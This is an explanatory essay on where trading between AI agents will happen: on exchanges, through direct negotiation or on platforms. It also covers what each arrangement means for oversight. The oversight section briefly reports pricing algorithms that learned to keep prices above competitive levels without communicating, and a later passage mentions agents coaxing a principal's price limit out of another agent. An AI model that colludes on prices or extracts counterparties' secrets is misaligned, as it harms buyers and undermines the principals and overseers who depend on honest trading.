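# Will commerce between AI agents centralize on exchanges, and what would that mean for oversight?

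## AI agents as traders and the ways a market can be organized

In commerce, an AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that searches, negotiates or pays on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Since 2025 economists have written a good deal about markets in which both buyer and seller use agents, and at least one AI company has run a small one with real goods. It is still unclear where such agents will do most of their trading. They could send bids and offers to central exchanges, as share traders do, or negotiate one to one, as people do over a used car. They could also spread across rival marketplaces owned by different companies. This matters for oversight because each arrangement leaves different records and gives different people the power to intervene.

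### What an agent does in a purchase

Suppose a firm that makes water pumps needs an hour of computing time for a stress simulation and a Portuguese translation of the manual for a new pump. The firm tells its agent what it wants and the most it will pay. The sellers have agents too. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, call the buyer's software an assistant agent and the seller's software a service agent.

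In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues list search, screening, quoting, negotiation and scheduling as parts of a purchase that an agent can do by computation at low cost. To buy the computing hour, the agent finds out who has free processors, rules out suppliers whose machines are too small, collects quotes, perhaps negotiates a lower price, and books a slot. Buying the translation takes more work, because the agent has to compare samples, agree on a deadline and on who corrects mistakes, and check the text when it arrives. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, and writing and enforcing contracts. Much of the argument about where agents will trade is about how markets change when those costs fall.

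The two purchases also differ in how much the firm has to explain. One hour on a given type of processor is much like another, but a good translation depends on terminology, tone and other things that the firm may never have put into words. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this can go wrong because the principal doesn't state its preferences fully or because the agent misreads what the principal did state. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, Claude models interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each and then traded their belongings for them, and one agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the deeper problem that current training methods leave even developers unsure what an agent is optimizing.

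### Kinds of venue, and how a market clears

A venue is any place, physical or digital, where traders agree on trades. The simplest arrangement is direct negotiation, or bilateral bargaining, in which one buyer and one seller settle terms between themselves. *Markets versus Negotiations* (Neeman and Vulkan, 2010) compares it to a bazaar. Pairs meet, haggle, and either trade or look for other partners, so different pairs can trade the same thing at different prices at the same moment. A request for quote is similar, but the buyer asks several sellers at once and takes the best reply.

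An exchange collects bids and offers from many traders and matches them by a fixed rule. A call market is an exchange that gathers sealed bids and offers and clears them together at one price. A six-trader example from Neeman and Vulkan, adapted here to computing hours, shows how clearing works. Three buyers value an hour at $10, $9 and $2. Three sellers can each supply one hour, at costs of $0, $1 and $8. A market-clearing price is one at which buyers want exactly as many hours as sellers will supply.

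| Price | Buyers willing to buy | Sellers willing to sell | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.50 | 3 | 2 | Shortage |
| $5.00 | 2 | 2 | Market clears with two trades |
| $8.50 | 2 | 3 | Glut |

Any price from $2 to $8 clears this market. The surplus of a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the two trades here create a total surplus of $18. The price affects only how that surplus is divided. At $3, the buyers get $13 and the sellers get $5, while at $7 the shares are reversed.

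Suppose the same six people instead haggle in pairs and split the difference. The $10 buyer meets the $8 seller, the $9 buyer meets the $0 seller, and the $2 buyer meets the $1 seller, so they trade at $9, $4.50 and $1.50. That makes three trades instead of two, but the total surplus is only $12, because an expensive seller and a buyer who hardly wanted the hour both traded. A luckier pairing would have produced the full $18. The comparison also assumes that everyone on the exchange bids honestly. With only three traders on a side, a buyer's bid can move the price, so he might do better by bidding less than the hour is worth to him. This matters less in a large market, where a single bid barely affects the price.

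In a continuous double auction, the form most stock exchanges use during the day, buyers and sellers post offers at any time, and a trade occurs when a buyer's offer is at least as high as a seller's. If a seller is already offering at $6 and the pump maker's agent bids $7, they trade immediately, usually at $6 because that offer came first. A minute later the price may be $5. Neeman and Vulkan define a centralized market as one where everyone trading at a given moment pays the same price. A continuous auction fits this definition more loosely than a call market, which fits it exactly.

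*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) shows that continuous trading and call markets both have drawbacks. Continuous trading rewards whoever arrives first, so firms spend heavily on speed. A call market removes that reward, but no price can form between clearings. Taiwan's stock exchange moved from frequent calls to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and mid-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Since agents also differ in speed, anyone building an exchange for them would presumably face the same trade-off.

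A platform is a privately run marketplace that brings buyers and sellers together but may let them set prices. Amazon, for example, makes sellers follow its formats, decides how to rank them and charges them referral fees, as Rothschild and colleagues describe, but independent sellers set their own prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a research version for agents, in which assistant agents and service agents deal with each other through one central market environment.

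It is easy to think of the exchange as the normal case and haggling as a leftover, but in finance it is closer to the reverse. Aldridge points out that most corporate bonds, swaps and foreign exchange change hands bilaterally, with a customer dealing with one dealer at a time. "Agentic markets are bilateral by default," she writes, because a buyer's agent that contacts a seller's agent is already bargaining one to one. (Her company, AbleBlox, develops one of the trading designs in her survey, though this observation doesn't depend on it.)

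### Four functions that can sit in different places

People who call a market "centralized" may mean different things, because a market has at least four functions: matching traders, setting prices, moving payment from buyer to seller, and bearing the loss if one side defaults, for instance if a computing supplier takes the money and the machine never starts. A single operator can perform any of these functions for everyone, or each pair of traders can handle it themselves, so a market can centralize some functions without centralizing the others.

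Craigslist, the classifieds site, centralizes the first function and little else. Everyone looks at the same listings, but each buyer and seller negotiate the price, arrange payment and bear the risk themselves. In tips reprinted on the City of Clarkston's *Craigslist Safety Zone* page, the company warns users that it offers no "buyer protection" or "seller certification". It also advises them to meet in person and to avoid escrow services, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive.

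In *Project Deal*, agents advertised in a shared Slack channel and bargained in pairs, much as people do on Craigslist, but Anthropic handled payments centrally. In one deal, the seller asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on $65. Anthropic gave each participant a $100 budget, added or subtracted whatever the agent had earned or spent, and paid out the balance as a gift card. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without moving money to one another. Outside an experiment, agents need some other way to pay, and Aldridge describes open protocols for this.

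Interest-rate derivatives, which companies and banks use to bet on or insure against changes in interest rates, have close to the opposite pattern. Customers and dealers negotiate many of these contracts away from any exchange. After the trade, though, a clearing house often becomes the counterparty to each side, so neither depends on the other's solvency. According to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), by the industry's trade association, ISDA, clearing houses stood behind 78.8% of these contracts at the end of 2025, or $527.3 trillion, measured by the nominal sums used to calculate payments. The figure is somewhat inflated because clearing turns one trade between two dealers into two contracts. Correcting for this, ISDA puts the share at no less than 64.9%. Even the lower figure shows that traders can negotiate prices separately while a few clearing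 houses take on most of the default risk.

Some designs for agent markets would centralize nearly everything on one platform. The auction platform in *Agent Exchange* (2025) would broadcast what a user needs, collect bids, choose a winner on price, quality, time and risk, handle the payment and track performance. Even this proposal is not fully centralized, because the platform would assign the job directly when there are too few bidders for a proper auction.

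The translation job shows how finely a market can divide a function. In *Diagon* (2026), a testbed where AI agents hire one another, an agent posts a task with a reward, and others send sealed bids with a price and a written proposal. After the winner delivers, the hiring agent reviews the work and pays between half and all of the winning bid. A careful translator can therefore still lose half the fee to a stingy client, and a client who receives a useless manual still pays half. The venue caps what either side can lose through the other's bad faith, but it does not take over the risk of default.

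Intermediaries can therefore remain useful even when search becomes easier. Rothschild and colleagues expect that a travel company, for example, might still be worth paying to provide insurance and settle disputes, even if agents could find every hotel without its help.

### What oversight has to achieve

The overseer may be a regulator, the operator of a venue, or the firm that sent the agent, and each needs to see more than the agents' messages. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Aldridge notes that some did so without communicating. If agents selling computing hours did the same, there would be no incriminating message to find. An investigator would need enough price data to tell a cartel from a shortage.

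Seeing a trade is little use to an overseer who can't attribute it to a principal. Suppose the pump maker's agent hires a translation agent, which hires another agent to do the tables, and the finished manual tells a mechanic to open a valve under pressure. Software cannot pay damages, so somebody has to trace the error back through the chain to a person or firm that can. This is harder with agents than with human contractors, partly because a principal may truthfully say it never asked for what its agent did. Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give agents reasons to behave well.

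The overseer must also be able to stop harm while it is happening, by blocking a trade, freezing a payment or shutting an agent out. Nobody could do this in *Project Deal*, because the agents did not go back to their principals for approval once trading began. Anthropic added that this was not a model for real deployments. Payment is an obvious place to intervene, provided that enough payments pass through an intermediary.

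Last, a failure in one place should not spread to others. Similarity between agents is a worry here. Aldridge points out that agents running on the same underlying model may share their errors, whereas the classic results on how well markets tolerate foolish traders assume that errors are independent. If a thousand firms' agents all misjudge the same computing supplier in the same week, its collapse hurts all of those firms at once. A clearing house could absorb the losses, but they could also cause it to fail.

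### Three positions on where trade will go

Neeman and Vulkan prove that, under fairly general conditions, traders who can choose between a centralized market and direct negotiation all end up in the centralized market. Rothschild and colleagues argue that once agents make communication easy enough, buyers and sellers could in principle find each other and bargain without a platform. Peivandi and Vohra (2021), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, argue that centralized markets fragment into several venues except in special circumstances.

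These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different functions. In Neeman and Vulkan's theorem, the choice is about how traders arrive at a price, while Rothschild and colleagues write mostly about finding and talking to a counterparty. None of the three claims is about who should bear the risk of default. The two theoretical results also predate current agents, and both Neeman and Vulkan and Peivandi and Vohra assume a uniform good that each trader buys or sells one unit at a time. An hour of computing time is reasonably close to such a good, but the translation of a pump manual is not, so even if one theorem completely prevailed over the other, it would still be unclear how the pump maker's agent hires its translator.

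## The case that trade will move to exchanges

The case for exchanges is strongest for uniform goods like computing hours. For such goods, Neeman and Vulkan prove that once enough traders use an exchange, nobody outside it can find a worthwhile trade. Buyers who value the good highly and sellers with low costs can trade profitably at many prices, but they do badly when they haggle, so they move to the exchange first. The remaining traders then have less reason to keep haggling. This can happen even if the exchange is no faster or cheaper to use.

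### Six traders choose where to trade

In the earlier example, three buyers value a computing hour at $10, $9 and $2, and three sellers have costs of $0, $1 and $8. At an exchange price of $5, the $10 buyer gains $5 and the $9 buyer gains $4. The $0 seller gains $5 and the $1 seller gains $4. The $2 buyer and the $8 seller don't trade.

If all six haggle instead, each trader's gain depends on whom he meets. Say each buyer is equally likely to meet each seller, and each pair splits the difference. The $10 buyer pays $5 to the $0 seller, $5.50 to the $1 seller or $9 to the $8 seller, so he gains $5, $4.50 or $1, an average of $3.50. The $9 buyer gains $3 on average, and the $2 buyer 50 cents. The example is symmetrical, so the sellers' averages match the buyers'.

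| Trader | Gain on the exchange at $5 | Average gain from haggling, random partners | Average gain from haggling, efficient matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 buyer, $0 seller | $5.00 | $3.50 | $4.75 |
| $9 buyer, $1 seller | $4.00 | $3.00 | $4.25 |
| $2 buyer, $8 seller | $0 | $0.50 | $0 |

All four eager traders do better on the exchange than with random partners. They can move there without the other two, because a price of $5 still clears the market. The $2 buyer and the $8 seller are then left with only each other, and no price suits both. They could move to the exchange too, but they wouldn't trade there either.

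Better matchmaking would not fix this. With random partners the six traders expect a total surplus of $14, compared with $18 on the exchange, because an eager buyer sometimes trades with the $8 seller. Neeman and Vulkan also try efficient matching, in which the $2 buyer and the $8 seller always meet and the four eager traders pair off at random among themselves. This raises the total surplus to $18, as on the exchange, but the traders divide it differently. The $10 buyer averages only $4.75, because half the time he meets the $1 seller and pays $5.50. The $9 buyer averages $4.25, because half the time he meets the $0 seller and pays $4.50.

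The $9 buyer would therefore rather haggle, but he can't make the $10 buyer and the $0 seller stay, and each of them gains 25 cents by leaving. Once they have gone, the best he can do is trade with the $1 seller for a gain of $4, the same as he would get on the exchange.

In bargaining, a buyer who values the hour more pays more for it, which is why Neeman and Vulkan called such traders "weak" in a 2001 working paper. On the exchange, the buyer who values the hour at $10 and the one who values it at $9 both pay $5.

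### What a pair of traders can keep

The general theorem covers a large number of traders over many periods. Each wants to buy or sell one hour (someone with five hours to sell counts as five traders). Each knows his own value or cost but can only guess at everyone else's. In each period he uses the exchange, negotiates directly or waits, and waiting reduces his gain from trading. Neeman and Vulkan make assumptions about the prices that bargaining produces instead of modeling it move by move, so one proof covers many styles of bargaining.

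The proof compares what a buyer with value *v* and a seller with cost *c* can expect to keep between them. If they traded with each other, they would create a surplus of *v* − *c*. On a large exchange they keep nearly all of that:

buyer's expected gain + seller's expected gain ≥ *v* − *c* − *ε*

Here *ε* is a small number that shrinks toward zero as more traders join. To see where it comes from, suppose the buyer bids *v*. If he had to buy at whatever price came up, he would gain *v* minus the price he expects. He does at least that well, because he doesn't buy when the price is above *v*. By the same reasoning, a seller who asks for *c* gains at least the price she expects minus *c*. If both expect the same price, it cancels when the two amounts are added.

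A buyer with a very high value expects a slightly higher price than the seller does, because he knows of at least one high bid, his own. This difference, *ε*, shrinks because one bid among thousands hardly moves the price. Traders on the exchange may also bid less than their true value, but only if that would leave them better off. Neeman and Vulkan assume that *ε* shrinks rather than proving it. They point out that Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams derived this result in 1994 for a market with a fixed number of traders.

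The second inequality concerns the most eager buyer and the most eager seller among those who negotiate directly. When they trade, they keep less:

buyer's expected gain + seller's expected gain ≤ *v* − *c* − *Δ*

*Δ* is greater than zero. The buyer sometimes meets the most eager seller, but he also meets sellers with higher costs, who tend to negotiate higher prices. On average, he pays at least what he would have paid the most eager seller. The seller has a similar problem with buyers who value the hour less. In the six-trader example, the $10 buyer and the $0 seller could create a surplus of $10 together. With random partners they keep a total of $7, split equally, so the pair's shortfall is $3. With efficient matching they keep $9.50, and the shortfall is 50 cents. On the exchange they keep the full $10.

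The second inequality rests on three assumptions about direct negotiation. First, trade is voluntary, so the price always lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Second, the price never falls when the cost or the value rises, and it strictly rises with at least one of them, as in most standard models of bargaining. Third, a trader who can meet and deal with one partner must sometimes deal with a slightly less eager one, if one is available. This last assumption rules out a matchmaker who always sends the $10 buyer to the $0 seller and the $9 buyer to the $1 seller. With such a matchmaker, direct negotiation would give everyone exactly what the exchange does, so nobody would have a reason to move.

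"Direct negotiation" is a broad category in this theorem. Neeman and Vulkan show that the second inequality also holds in a market where buyers and sellers go from dealer to dealer asking for quotes, and in one where each seller runs her own auction. Many people would call either of these a marketplace, but Neeman and Vulkan group both with the forms of trade that lose traders to exchanges, because neither has a single price and eager traders tend to get the worse prices.

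### How direct trade unravels

Economists call it "unraveling" when traders leave one form of trade step by step until no worthwhile deals remain there. Suppose thousands of people trade computing hours on an exchange and thousands more negotiate directly. The most eager negotiators switch to the exchange first. Because both buyers and sellers switch, the exchange price may hardly change, but those still negotiating have worse trading partners. A buyer who values an hour at $8 had been content to haggle because he sometimes met a seller with a cost of zero. If the lowest cost among the remaining sellers is $2, his average deal is worse. He may now be one of the most eager buyers left, so he switches too, and the remaining sellers lose a good customer. This continues until every remaining buyer values an hour at less than it would cost any remaining seller to supply it.

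Neeman and Vulkan prove by contradiction that trade can't stop moving to the exchange while worthwhile trades remain outside it. They suppose that it does stop, and that the most eager buyer and seller still outside are both content to stay there. These two must then keep at least as much between them by negotiating as they would on the exchange. But by negotiating they keep at most *v* − *c* − *Δ*, and once the exchange is large enough, they would keep at least *v* − *c* − *Δ*/2 there. Because *Δ* is greater than zero, they would keep more on the exchange, so they can't both be content to stay outside it.

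Patience complicates this argument, which matters for software agents because they can wait a long time for a bargain. In one of Neeman and Vulkan's examples, a trader on the exchange has a two-thirds chance of trading in each period and gains 0.5 when he does. In direct negotiation, his chance is only one in nine, but he gains 0.9. The exchange is better in any single period, with an average gain of 0.33 against 0.10, but a trader with unlimited patience would do better to keep negotiating until he got 0.9. To account for this, the proof uses a comparison that favors direct negotiation. It includes periods without a trade when averaging gains on the exchange, but excludes them for direct negotiation. Eager traders still prefer a large exchange.

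### Getting traders to move together

None of this helps a buyer who goes to the exchange while everyone else negotiates directly, because that buyer finds nobody to trade with. A situation is a Nash equilibrium if no one can gain by changing only their own choice, so both everyone negotiating directly and everyone using the exchange are equilibria. Neeman and Vulkan choose between them by asking what happens when groups can change their choices together.

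They show that trade on the exchange is a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that no group of any size can change its choices without hurting at least one of its members. Suppose 50 buyers and 50 sellers agree to leave the exchange and deal with one another. The most eager buyer and the most eager seller in the group would together keep at most *v* − *c* − *Δ*, whereas on a large exchange they kept nearly all of *v* − *c*. At least one of them would lose by leaving, and so has no reason to agree.

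Direct trade fails even a weaker test, called coalition-proofness. An equilibrium passes if no group can gain from a joint move that would hold together, meaning that no smaller group inside it would then want to break away. Suppose a market has 1,000 copies of each of the six traders, all haggling with random partners. If 100 of the $10 buyers and 100 of the $0 sellers, together about 3% of the market, move to an exchange and trade at $5, each gains $5 instead of $3.50. Neeman and Vulkan's general proof works the same way, with a group made up only of the most eager buyers and sellers.

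The group needs a balance of buyers and sellers. If 101 such buyers come for 100 sellers, the buyers bid the price up to $10 and keep nothing, and if there is one seller too many, the price falls to zero. In their proof, Neeman and Vulkan handle this by making the numbers in the group partly random, with the odds set so that the average price comes out right. A few hundred strangers would probably find that hard to arrange by telephone.

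The theorem also doesn't specify how many traders are enough. The proof requires *ε* to be at most half of *Δ*, so the number depends on how much eager traders lose when they negotiate. If they lose $3 of every $10 of surplus, a fairly small exchange should be able to attract them. If they lose only 50 cents, the exchange has to be large enough that a single bid hardly affects its price.

Models in which traders learn from experience, without forming groups, give a weaker result. Alós-Ferrer and Kirchsteiger (2015) find that venues where the price clears the market are always stable, but that some other venues are too, so traders can get stuck in them. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2017), in *Trader matching and the selection of market institutions*, find that centralized venues last whatever the alternatives are, though some decentralized venues with several prices for the same good can also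 last. The claim that everyone ends up on the exchange therefore depends a good deal on whether traders can coordinate a move.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *Markets versus Negotiations: An Experimental Investigation* (2006), Tamar Kugler, Neeman and Vulkan tested the prediction with human traders. They gave participants different values and costs and let each trade one unit, either in a central call market or by bargaining with one partner. Direct bargaining unraveled in the order that the theorem predicts. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers increasingly found the central market more attractive, until "few opportunities for mutually beneficial trade" remained outside it. A 2003 version of the paper made the slightly stronger claim that "almost no opportunities" remained.

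*Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Kirchsteiger, 2021) reports that the eager traders in this experiment led the move because they learned faster than the others to gather in the central market. It also reports that the experimenters designed the one-to-one matching to maximize trade. If that means the largest possible number of deals, the design may have sped up the unraveling. In the six-trader example, the only way to get three deals is to pair one of the eager buyers with the $8 seller, and eager buyers leave because of deals like that.

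Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran a larger experiment of their own, with 480 people in 30 groups of eight buyers and eight sellers. In each of 25 rounds, everyone chose between two venues and could then trade up to six units. One venue was a continuous double auction, and in the other, sellers posted prices. After every round, all participants saw the prices and the number of traders at both venues.

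The outcome depended on the sellers' costs. In half of the groups, each extra unit cost a seller more to produce than the last. These groups soon gathered at the double auction, and the posted-price venue went mostly unused. In the other half, every unit cost the same to produce. Those groups moved to the auction more slowly, and both venues were still active in the final round.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain this by who gets the surplus. Competition in the auction pushes the price down toward the cost of the last unit sold. If costs rise from unit to unit, a seller still makes money on her earlier, cheaper units, but if every unit costs the same, she makes almost nothing. She would then rather be at a venue with higher prices, even if it has fewer customers. Neeman and Vulkan's first inequality is compatible with this because it concerns the total that a buyer and seller keep, and nearly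 all of that can go to the buyer.

The result weakens the computing example, because a firm with idle processors can probably supply the tenth hour at about the same cost as the first. The same is probably true of many other digital services. Buyers' agents would have good reason to use an exchange for these services, but sellers' agents would have reason to keep posting prices elsewhere.

### Traders who fear a bad price

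Neeman and Vulkan assume that traders care only about their average gain, but the pump maker may also want a predictable price. If the exchange price on the day could be $3 or $7, the pump maker might prefer to agree on $5 with one supplier in advance, and a supplier who dislikes uncertainty might accept. Such agreements would keep some trade off the exchange.

Neeman and Vulkan reply that a futures market, where people agree today on a price for later delivery, could provide the same protection. The traders who most fear price swings would pay the most to avoid them, so they are the most eager to buy insurance. The other side of a private deal can charge them extra for that fear, but in a large futures market they pay the same price as everyone else. Private insurance deals should therefore unravel too, by the same argument Neeman and Vulkan used for the good itself.

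This reply is a fair extension of the theorem, but it relies on a second central market, which would also need enough traders. There might be plenty of buyers for an hour of computing today but very few for an hour on a particular kind of processor next Thursday afternoon. The evidence from finance is mixed at best. Interest-rate swaps largely serve to pass on the risk of price changes, yet Aldridge points out that most of them are still traded one-to-one. Neeman and Vulkan themselves accept that direct trade may survive for other reasons, such as differences in the quality of goods or fees charged by the exchange's operator.

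### The rule that agent protocols leave out

Aldridge looks at what is missing from the technical standards that agents already use, rather than at where traders would choose to go. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to reach outside tools and data. x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets them pay for things. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, adds public registries where others can look up an agent's identity, clients' feedback on it and independent checks of its work. None of these standards settles who gets a scarce resource when many agents want it, so Aldridge calls them "connective" and not "allocative".

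Payment through x402 shows what she means. An agent asks a server for something, such as an hour on a processor, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a digital currency and repeats the request. An intermediary checks and settles the payment, and the server then delivers. The agent can only pay the posted price or go elsewhere. If the price is $8, the seller's cost is $3 and the pump maker values the hour at $7, they don't trade, even though a trade would create $4 of surplus.

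These protocols give scarce goods to whoever pays first. If a seller has one hour left at $6 and ten agents want it, the fastest agent gets it, even if another needs it more. On an exchange, the highest bidder would get it.

Smarter haggling can't fully make up for this. Aldridge cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private. If the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs, no method of bargaining can complete every worthwhile trade while leaving both sides free to walk away, making honesty their best policy and needing no outside subsidy. In a market with many traders, the loss can be much smaller. In McAfee's 1992 auction design, the auctioneer sets the price using bids from people who don't get to trade. In the six-trader example, those are the $2 buyer and the $8 seller, and the price halfway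 between them is $5. Both worthwhile trades go ahead, and none of the four people who trade can get a better price by lying. In other cases, the auctioneer has to cancel the least valuable of the worthwhile trades.

Traders on an exchange don't need to be clever, either. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder had computer programs bid at random in a continuous double auction. When the rules stopped them from trading at a loss, the programs captured almost as much of the available surplus as human traders did. An exchange might therefore work tolerably well even with mediocre agents, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

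Still, the missing rule for allocation need not come from an exchange. Aldridge concludes that some central mechanism is needed, but the one she develops for shopping agents doesn't use prices. She argues that an agent can't easily rank hundreds of headphones but can easily report how much its principal cares about a few features, such as battery life and sound quality. Her algorithm finds the combination of features that best separates the products, scores both products and shoppers on it, and matches them in order. Across 100 simulated markets, 15.6% of the agents ended up worse off than they would expect to be from a random draw, compared with 50.3% when the allocation was random. But only 22 of the markets passed her test for whether everyone could be better off, and an agent can sometimes gain by lying about what its principal wants.

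*Agent Exchange* proposes another way to fill the gap, an auction platform that has more to do with prices. It is modeled on online advertising, where companies bid to show a particular person an ad and an auction picks the winner within a tenth of a second. On the platform, groups of agents called hubs would bid in a similar way for tasks that people want done.

In the worked example, someone needs a last-minute business trip to Beijing for under $3,000. One hub offers a trip costing $2,800 with an 85% success rate and adds a fee of $336, which takes the total over budget. Another offers first-class flights and the Ritz-Carlton for $5,500 plus a fee. The winner has cheaper flights and a cheaper hotel, for a total of $2,365 including its fee, and a success rate of 90%. (The winner's fee is its failure rate multiplied by the cost of the trip, so it would earn more per trip if it were less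 reliable, which is presumably not what the designers had in mind.)

The Agent Exchange would be a single marketplace for everyone, run by one company, but each auction would serve only one buyer, so two people who want to go to Beijing on the same day could pay quite different amounts. It therefore isn't an exchange in Neeman and Vulkan's sense. It looks more like a market where each seller runs her own auction, with the roles reversed, and they count that market as direct negotiation. If their reasoning also applies to auctions run by buyers, the Agent Exchange would lose its most eager users to a true exchange, at least for tasks that, probably unlike a business trip to Beijing, are uniform enough to have a single price.

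### Whether agents strengthen the case

The theorem predates language-model agents, so any claim about how they affect it is inference. The most promising change is that agents could make a joint move much easier to organize. Suppose someone opens an exchange for computing hours and accepts conditional orders. The pump maker's agent could offer to buy an hour on Friday if at least 300 buyers and 300 sellers have made similar offers by then. If too few sign up, the orders lapse and nobody loses anything. People could do the same, but few would bother for a $10 purchase. Sending the order privately to the operator also avoids a problem with organizing in public, where sellers may charge more to buyers who say they are especially eager.

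Agents should also make it cheaper to trade on exchanges. Neeman and Vulkan mention that traders may stay away from a market because of the cost of getting there or because it opens only occasionally. Neither should be much of an obstacle for software agents. But agents also make direct negotiation cheaper, and if both costs fall by about the same amount, exchanges gain no advantage.

The exchange could have a bigger advantage if agents are bad at keeping secrets. The pump maker normally has to tell its agent the most it will pay. If a seller's agent can infer this limit from the conversation, or coax it out of the buyer's agent, it can push the price up toward the limit. In the theorem, *Δ* would be larger, and eager principals would have more to gain by leaving. On a large exchange, the agent can submit the limit as its bid, because one bid has almost no effect on the price. Tests with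 language models can measure how well agents guard such information.

Better search weakens the case for the exchange, however. The theorem assumes that an eager buyer can't avoid sometimes dealing with a costlier seller, and an agent that can query every supplier in a second might come close to avoiding it. Neeman and Vulkan discuss earlier research which found that haggling may produce the same result as an exchange if there are very many traders, they are anonymous and endlessly patient, and there is no uncertainty about overall supply and demand. Agents could help with numbers and anonymity. But they can't make a principal patient if it needs its stress simulation by Friday, and they can't tell in advance how many other firms will want processors that day. So eager traders would probably still lose something by haggling, but perhaps not much. If a good agent could raise the $10 buyer's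 average gain from direct deals to $4.95, he would gain only five cents by moving to the exchange, and a ten-cent fee would keep him away.

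## The case that agents will deal with each other directly

One argument for direct dealing is that exchanges need goods that are alike, and much of what people and firms buy is not. Another is that people put up with exchanges and platforms partly because searching and haggling take so much of their time, while an agent can do both for little money. If the pump maker's agent can find a supplier, explain the job and agree on terms for a few cents, it may not need an intermediary. This second argument is convincing for finding suppliers and describing jobs, but less so for prices, because a buyer and a seller still have reasons to hide what they would accept, however long they talk.

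### What the middleman was for

Shahidi and colleagues start from economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that transaction costs shape how firms and markets work. Many of these costs come from the time people spend on a transaction. Realtors and headhunters are paid to spend that time for others, and platforms such as Upwork and Airbnb were created to save it. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take hold first in these markets. Someone hiring a freelancer on Upwork looks at a few profiles out of thousands, but an agent can read them all. It can also negotiate with dozens of freelancers at once and keep going for months. In one of their examples, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

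Rothschild and colleagues put more weight on the effort of explaining what you want. Someone who wants a new tax preparer may stay with the old one because she dreads describing her finances again. Caterers can vary almost everything about a meal, but many offer only a basic contact form and then call back. Platforms deal with this by standardizing what each side can say. If a buyer's agent can explain an unusual request to any seller's agent in ordinary language, standardization loses much of its value, so Rothschild and colleagues think platforms could become unnecessary.

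Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most optimistic case. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines agents bargaining over things that nobody now buys or sells. A delivery truck's agent would see a fee for driving down a street where a child has asthma, and would either pay the residents or take another route. He admits that some people will hold out for absurd sums, for instance when a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. He proposes that the homeowners privately enter their minimum prices into a program, which makes the developer a single offer and pays everyone the same amount. This is close to a call market, so some of the bargaining would still go through a central mechanism.

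Agents could also change what is traded. Rothschild and colleagues describe a newspaper's agent writing an article for one reader that leaves out whatever she already knows. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to customize more as it gets cheaper to discover what each customer wants. If they are right, uniform goods will make up a smaller share of trade, and exchanges will have less to sell.

### Goods that have no single price

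Suppose the pump maker wants to train software to detect worn bearings and needs a contractor to label 10,000 recordings of pump noise by fault. Before the two sides can set a meaningful price, they have to agree on how to treat doubtful recordings, how many errors are acceptable and whether the contractor may keep the data. If an exchange sold "one labeling job" at a single price, clients would send it their hardest jobs, and the contractors most willing to take them would be those who did the least careful work.

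The exchange could define grades of jobs, as commodity exchanges do for wheat, but five relevant features with four levels each would make 1,024 grades. Two thousand clients would average about two per grade, too few for Neeman and Vulkan's theorem, which applies only when there are so many traders that one bid hardly moves the price.

A conversation between agents suits this kind of job better. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses the example of choosing a caterer. The customer's agent questions the caterers' agents, which helps the customer avoid a bad match. But a marketplace first suggests which caterers to talk to, based on feedback from earlier customers.

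*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a Strange Loop Canon blog essay with a simulated market for contractors, builds on earlier work by Peng Shi, who found that central matching works well when customers' wants are easy to describe and breaks down when they aren't. A web form can record that you want a contractor who turns up on time, but it can't easily record your taste in postmodern living rooms. Platforms can use language models too, though, which considerably weakens the case for direct dealing.

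In the simulation, customers described what they wanted in free text, and a language model turned the text into weights on six attributes. This improved matches and made central matching workable for jobs that would otherwise have required customers to search for themselves. Search still worked better when each message took little attention. Most of the benefit came from the model's reading of the text, and follow-up questions added little. At least in this simple market, a platform with a good text box could provide most of the benefit of free conversation.

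Agents also have trouble representing complicated tastes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search on people's behalf but represent them slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two others face to face than by having a clone search an unlimited number. The pump maker might likewise learn more from giving two contractors 100 recordings each than from having its agent compare 5,000 contractors on paper. This is a reason to doubt agents but not to prefer an exchange, which would know even less about the job.

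So custom work will probably still be priced job by job. The argument that the two sides will also find each other without a platform is much weaker.

### Dealing with the same partner again

Custom work gives both sides chances to cheat, and people often protect themselves by returning to a partner they know. Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, models how this works. In her model, people either exchange favors over time with one partner or use money to trade with strangers. Anyone who refuses a favor loses the partner and has to deal with strangers from then on. A relationship therefore lasts only if

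future value of the relationship − cost of today's favor ≥ value of dealing with strangers

Suppose the contractor got some labels wrong and would have to spend $400 to redo them. Future work for the pump maker is worth $1,000 to her, and looking for other clients is worth $500. She redoes the labels, because the future work is still worth $600 after that cost. If agents make new clients so easy to find that looking for them is worth $700, she leaves the labels as they are and looks for other clients.

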